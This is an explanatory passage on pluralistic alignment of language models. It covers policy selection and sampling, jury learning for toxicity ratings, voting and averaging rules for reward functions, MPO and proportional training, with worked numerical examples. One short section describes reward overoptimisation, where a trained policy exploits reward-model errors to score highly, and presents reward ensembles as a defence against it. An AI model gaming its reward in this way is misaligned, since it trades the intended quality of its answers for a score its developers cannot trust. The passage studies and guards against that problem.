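*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies personalisation as a form of steerable pluralism. Choosing among k policies is a coarser form of personalisation that requires no training for each user. The system can match a user's stated preference to a description of each policy, or ask the user to compare a few responses. With eight policies, it needs at least three comparisons to be sure of finding the right one, because each answer can at best halve the number of candidates.

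The developer has to describe the policies accurately, which may be hard if training found the reward functions without labels. A label such as "religious" or "young" could also stereotype the people it refers to. Sorensen and colleagues point out that someone must decide which perspectives users may select, since some, such as hate speech, may be unacceptable.

### Sampling a policy

Sampling a policy at random is closely related to random dictatorship, a rule in social choice theory that picks one person at random and adopts that person's first choice. Under that rule, each response wins with a probability equal to its share of first choices. Sampling a policy does the same with k representatives, so the quotas for first place in positional proportionality matter most here. In the earlier example with k = 5, the response that 47 of 100 people rank first comes first in at least two of the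 five output rankings. If each policy nearly always gives its top response, users see that response at least about 40% of the time.

Sampling could restore variety that ordinary alignment training removes. Sorensen and colleagues measured the distance between the distributions of language models' answers and human survey answers, before and after alignment training. A distance of zero means the two distributions match. For US answers to questions about global opinion, the distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma-7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Nearly all the models they tested moved further from the human answers, though these models are now old.

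A system that draws a new policy for every message might contradict itself within a conversation, so it should draw once at the start. Halpern and colleagues consider sampling most valuable for creative work, such as stories and images, where repeated requests should produce different results.

### Jury learning

The jury idea predates current chatbots. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) applied it to deciding whether online comments are toxic. The paper's system predicts how each annotator would rate a new comment and lets a practitioner decide whose ratings count, whereas a standard classifier learns only the majority's label, with no record of who disagreed.

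The data came from 17,280 annotators, who rated 107,620 social media comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Five people rated each comment. If ratings of 1 or more count as toxic, annotators disagreed with one another 35.9% of the time.

The prediction model combines a language model with a recommender system, the kind of software that predicts which films a viewer will like. The language model turns a comment into a list of numbers. The system also learns a list of numbers for each annotator and each demographic group. Another network uses all these lists to predict the annotator's rating. The system then reaches a verdict in five steps.

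1. The practitioner fills 12 seats by specifying characteristics, for example six women and six men, or four seats for Black jurors.
2. The system randomly selects annotators who fit the seats.
3. It predicts each juror's rating and averages the 12 predictions.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with many different juries of the same composition.
5. It returns the median of the juries' averages.

The median limits the effect of bad predictions for a few jurors. The system also shows what share of juries with the same composition reach a given verdict, for example that 85% of them find a comment toxic.

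On unseen comments, the model predicted individual annotators' ratings with an average error of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. A version given the annotators' groups but not their identities had an error of 0.81, so about two thirds of the improvement came from information about individuals. This supports the view that demographic groups are a poor substitute for people's actual preferences. The error fell most for Black annotators, from 1.12 to 0.65.

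Gordon and colleagues also ran a test on 550 comments that ten people had rated. Their predictions of the average rating were off by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier.

They then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries and analysed 16 of the designs. In the original dataset, the typical group of annotators was 74% White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as large a share of non-White jurors and 31.5 times as large a share of non-binary jurors. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications.

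The 14% shows that the choice of jurors matters, but it does not measure whether the new decisions were better. The moderators were also not trying to represent the whole population proportionally. Most gave extra seats to groups that the example comments targeted, which is a reasonable way to judge harassment.

The interface can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. Suppose eight jurors come from a group with a predicted rating of 0.5, four come from a group with a predicted rating of 1.5, and an average above 1 counts as toxic. The average is 0.83, so the comment does not count as toxic. Replacing three jurors from the first group with three from the second raises the average to 1.08 and reverses the verdict. A developer could run the same test on a jury of reward functions to see how much an answer depends on the jury's makeup.

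*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applies juries to reward models for language models. Its first stage uses a method such as LoRe to fit a few shared reward functions and a set of weights for each annotator. Every annotator then has a personal reward function and is a potential juror. The next two stages are democratic filtering and jury adaptation. The paper presents its implementations as proofs of concept. Because each juror needs only a few weights, a developer can keep thousands of potential jurors and select a panel later, whereas ranking compression fixes the k jurors in advance.

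### Proportional seats without proportional results

A minority can have a proportional share of the jury and still lose every decision. Suppose 60% of people prefer blunt answers and 40% prefer tactful ones on every prompt. A proportional jury of five has three jurors who prefer blunt answers and two who prefer tactful ones. If the jury decides by majority, the blunt side wins on all 1,000 of 1,000 prompts. Sampling one juror at random for each prompt would let the tactful side win on about 400.

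The minority does better if people divide differently on different issues. Someone outvoted on tone may be in the majority on length or on political questions. But if the same people lose every time, a proportional jury leaves them no better off than a single reward function would.

A well-calibrated jury may choose the same answer as a single reward function. With unlimited data, a Bradley–Terry reward follows Borda's rule. Halpern and colleagues add in their survey that if the developer first reduces the votes on each pair to a majority label, the reward follows Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. Both rules use only pairwise vote shares, so a jury that matches those shares exactly and votes by the same rule must pick the same response. Its members' votes would still make the disagreement visible.

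### How the voting rule changes the winner

Suppose three jurors rank the responses (a,b,c) and two rank them (b,c,a).

| Response | First places | Borda points (2, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 6 |
| b | 2 | 7 |
| c | 0 | 2 |

Response a has the most first-place votes and beats each of the others by three votes to two. But b wins under Borda's rule, because every juror ranks it first or second.

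The result could also depend on which responses happen to be generated. Suppose c is almost a copy of b. Without c, response a would beat b by three points to two under Borda's rule, so adding the near-copy makes b win. If only first places count, near-copies can instead make an answer lose. If the three blunt jurors each favor a different version of the same blunt answer, each version gets one vote, and the only tactful answer wins with two.

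Halpern and colleagues note that language models often generate many variants of one answer, and that exact copies are easier to remove than near-copies. A developer should therefore merge similar responses before the vote, though deciding what counts as similar takes some judgment.

A jury can also have no clear winner. Suppose three jurors rank responses 1, 2 and 3 as (1,2,3), (2,3,1) and (3,1,2). Two jurors prefer 1 to 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. Each response gets one first-place vote and three Borda points. If the system compares two responses and then matches the winner against the third, the response that enters last always wins. For example, 1 beats 2 and then loses to 3.

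Compression can create such a cycle. The four-person profile used throughout contains these three rankings and a second copy of (1,2,3), so responses 1 and 3 tie and the majorities don't form a cycle. With k = 3, dropping one copy of (1,2,3) still satisfies pairwise proportionality, but response 3 then beats response 1 by two votes to one, which completes the cycle. The developer needs a rule for ties and cycles, such as a random choice among the tied responses.

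### Why averaging needs a common scale

A jury can average its members' scores instead of voting. This takes strength of preference into account, but only if the scores mean the same thing for every juror.

Suppose two jurors score a at 1 and b at 0, while a third scores a at 0 and b at 10. The averages are 0.67 for a and 3.33 for b, so b wins. If we divide the third juror's scores by 10, the averages become 0.67 and 0.33, and a wins. Each juror's ranking is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the rankings whether the third juror cares ten times as much or just uses larger numbers.

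A common fix is to rescale each juror's scores to have the same average and spread. With two responses, averaging the rescaled scores across jurors amounts to a majority vote. Rescaling also gives a juror whose scores barely differ the same weight as one whose scores differ enormously.

Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of rules for combining jurors' scores that runs from the plain average to the lowest score, with the geometric mean in between. Suppose three jurors score one response 9, 9 and 1, and another 5, 5 and 5. The first has the higher average, 6.3 against 5, but the lower geometric mean, 4.3 against 5. Multiplying one juror's scores by a positive constant can't change which response has the highest geometric mean, but adding a constant can. The reverse is true of the plain average, so neither rule works when each juror's scores have both an arbitrary zero point and arbitrary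 units.

Judging a policy by its worst-off group also requires a common zero point. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, address this by replacing each reward r with

r(x, y) − β log E[exp(r(x, y′)/β)],

where the average E is over responses y′ from the reference model, and β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from that model. If we add 10 to every score, the second term also rises by 10, so the result stays the same. They describe this as putting the rewards on a shared scale. However, it does not remove differences in units, because doubling all of one function's scores still changes the result.

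### What each use costs to run

Suppose a jury of eight reward models judges 16 responses, and each juror scores every response. Eight separate networks would need 16 × 8 = 128 evaluations. If the jurors are instead final layers on one large shared network, that network runs only 16 times, once per response. The final layers still compute 128 scores, but this takes almost no time.

The table counts passes of a large network over a whole response. It assumes that all networks are the same size and all responses are the same length, and it ignores the prompt.

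| Use | Responses generated | Responses read by reward networks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury, eight separate networks | 16 | 128 | 144 |
| Jury, shared network | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Menu from eight policies | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| User choice or sampling | 1 | 0 | 1 |

To synthesize the eight answers, a model must also read them and write a new one. Writing takes longer than reading, because a model writes one token at a time but can read a finished response all at once.

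The methods in the last two rows save computation but still require a trained policy for each reward function, while a jury needs only one policy. The developer could also train that policy on the jury's verdicts, so that the system generates one response per prompt and needs no jury when it answers users. But the trained policy would again tend to give everyone the jury's winner.

### Mixing trained policies

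A fifth option is to combine the policies into one. Mixing Preference Optimization (MPO), by Wang and colleagues, does this with the weighted product described earlier for policies trained on basis functions. For K policies, it raises the probability that each policy k gives a response to the power of that policy's weight λ_k, then multiplies the results.

This gives different results from sampling. Suppose two policies have equal weight, a and b are their favorite answers, and c is a compromise.

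| Response | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Sampling | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 79% | 1% | 40% | 24% |
| b | 1% | 79% | 40% | 24% |
| c | 20% | 20% | 20% | 53% |

Sampling keeps both favorites common, while multiplication favors the response to which neither policy assigns a low probability. MPO is therefore better for finding common ground than for showing the range of opinion.

A developer can set the weights by hand or let MPO choose them to help the worst-served objective. In the second case, it looks for the weights that minimise the average logarithm of

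Z(x, λ) = Σ_y π₁(y | x)^λ₁ × … × π_K(y | x)^λ_K.

Z is the sum of the products before rescaling. It equals 1 if one policy has all the weight and is lower when the weight is spread over policies that favor different responses. The search needs responses from the reference model and their probabilities under each policy, but no further reinforcement learning.

Wang and colleagues tested MPO on Qwen 2.5-7B with three objectives: helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. They compared it with MaxMin-RLHF and with Reward Soups, which averages the parameters of the trained models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged whether each model's answers beat the reference model's, and the table shows each model's win rate on its weakest objective.

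| Model | Weak penalty (β = 0.1) | Strong penalty (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single-objective policy | 44.4% | 47.6% |
| Reward Soups | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6% | 46.1% |
| MPO | 46.3% | 53.1% |

MPO came first in both cases, but with the weak penalty its lead was small and it still lost to the reference model on its weakest objective. In that test it also gave the humor policy almost no weight, because the harmlessness policy already scored well on humor. This makes sense when the policies represent qualities of an answer, but if they represented groups of people, one group would have almost no direct influence on the result.

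The objectives in this test were not groups of people, so the test gives little evidence about how well MPO would represent a population. MPO also has to keep every policy in memory and run all of them for each answer. With eight policies, one answer takes eight passes, as many as generating a menu of eight answers.

### Training one proportional policy directly

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, avoid separate reward functions altogether. They train one policy that should give each response about as often as people rank it first. Pairwise votes don't reveal these shares, but they do limit them. Everyone who ranks a response first prefers it to every alternative, so the share of first choices can't exceed the response's lowest vote share against any alternative. Call this limit u_i for response i. The policy gives response i with probability

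π(i) = u_i / Σ_j u_j.

When a population splits 60–40 between two responses, the limits are 0.6 and 0.4, so the policy matches the population exactly. In the four-person profile, the limits are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which are the shares of first choices.

The method can't always be this accurate. Suppose half the people rank three responses (b,a,c) and the other half rank them (c,a,b). Every pairwise vote share is 50%, so the policy gives each response a third of the time. But it should give b and c half the time each and never give a, because nobody ranks a first.

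Kim and colleagues prove that every response gets at least 1/Σ_j u_j of its proper share. In this example the bound is two thirds, and b and c get exactly that fraction. A developer can calculate the bound from the votes alone and see when the policy might be far from the proper shares. The paper also proves that with M responses, no method based on pairwise votes can guarantee more than 2/M of the proper share.

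The proportionality score is the lowest ratio, across all responses, of a response's probability to its share of first choices, and a score of 1 is perfect. The first test used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The others used a language model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on simulated preferences. The win rate is how often people would prefer the policy's output to a random film in the first test, or to the original model's answer in the others.

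| Test | Ordinary training: win rate | Ordinary training: lowest ratio | Proportional training: win rate | Proportional training: lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 77.8% | 0 | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| Favorite colors | 85.7% | 0.00 | 61.6% | 0.09 |
| Level of expertise | 77.0% | 0.13 | 76.1% | 0.14 |
| Writing style | 84.8% | 0.38 | 84.0% | 0.50 |

The film test shows a real gain in proportionality but a large loss in popularity. The evidence from the language tasks is mixed. One color got only 9% of its proper share even under proportional training, and the improvement on expertise was tiny. Kim and colleagues attribute some of the weaker contrast on expertise and style to noise from using GPT-4.1 to classify which group each answer suited.

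A proportional policy unavoidably loses some popularity, because it must sometimes return other responses even when a majority prefers one response to every alternative. A strict majority rule would always return the majority's choice. A setting in the method lets the developer move gradually between majority rule and proportionality.

Training requires about the same resources as ordinary RLHF, and the system has only one policy to serve. But users can't choose between separate viewpoints, and auditors can't inspect them individually. The method also uses only people's first choices, so it can't account for a second choice that most people might accept. Separate reward functions are still better if users need a menu or a choice of perspectives.

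### Ensembles that guard against reward errors

Developers also combine reward models to guard against the models' errors, rather than to represent people. A policy trained hard on one reward model may find responses that score highly only because of the model's mistakes, a problem known as reward overoptimisation. A developer can instead train several reward models on the same judgments from different random starting points. If their scores for a response differ, at least one is wrong, so the developer can take the lowest score or subtract a penalty for the difference.

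This caution would be a mistake if the reward functions represent different viewpoints. Suppose three reward functions give a blunt answer a score of 1 and two give it −1, while all five give a bland answer 0. If each answer is judged by its lowest score, the bland answer wins. That is sensible if the scores differ because of errors, but if they differ because people have different preferences, it gives every juror a veto.

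A developer could train several copies of each reward function to help tell whether a disagreement comes from error or from a difference in preference. Disagreement among copies of the same function suggests error. If each function's copies agree with one another but differ from the copies of another function, that suggests a difference in preference. With five viewpoints and three copies of each, this requires 15 reward models.

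Sorensen and colleagues suggest that using several objectives can itself reduce overoptimisation. This is plausible for a jury, because a bad response wins only if several members score it too highly. It is less plausible for sampling or user choice, because each policy there is optimised for a single reward function, including its errors.

### When one answer is better

Some disagreements should not be reflected in the answers. If 10% of annotators believe a false claim, a proportional set of k = 10 reward functions may include one that favors the claim, and sampling from the set would then repeat it in about one answer out of ten. Sorensen and colleagues treat an answer as correct, rather than merely reasonable, if it can be conclusively verified or if the overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds agree with it.

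For factual questions, voting works better than sampling. If nine jurors are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 98% of the time, compared with 80% for a randomly chosen juror. Reward models trained on similar data tend to share mistakes, so voting's real advantage would be smaller. When an answer can be verified, checking it is better than voting or sampling.

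The system first has to recognise which questions are factual. It could mistake the date of Malaysia's independence for a simple fact and suppress a valid answer, since people can defend both 1957 and 1963. It could also treat a settled question as open and give an error equal standing with the correct answer.

Safety limits should also not depend on the vote. A developer can remove unacceptable responses before the jury votes, so that no majority can select one. With sampling, the system can check the chosen policy's answer and draw a policy again if the answer fails. A policy whose answers often fail will then be used less often than its weight implies, which is a deliberate departure from proportionality.

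Varied answers may also be undesirable where consistency matters, and Sorensen and colleagues give customer support as an example. Two customers who ask about the same refund should hear the same policy, even if annotators disagreed about how generous it should be.
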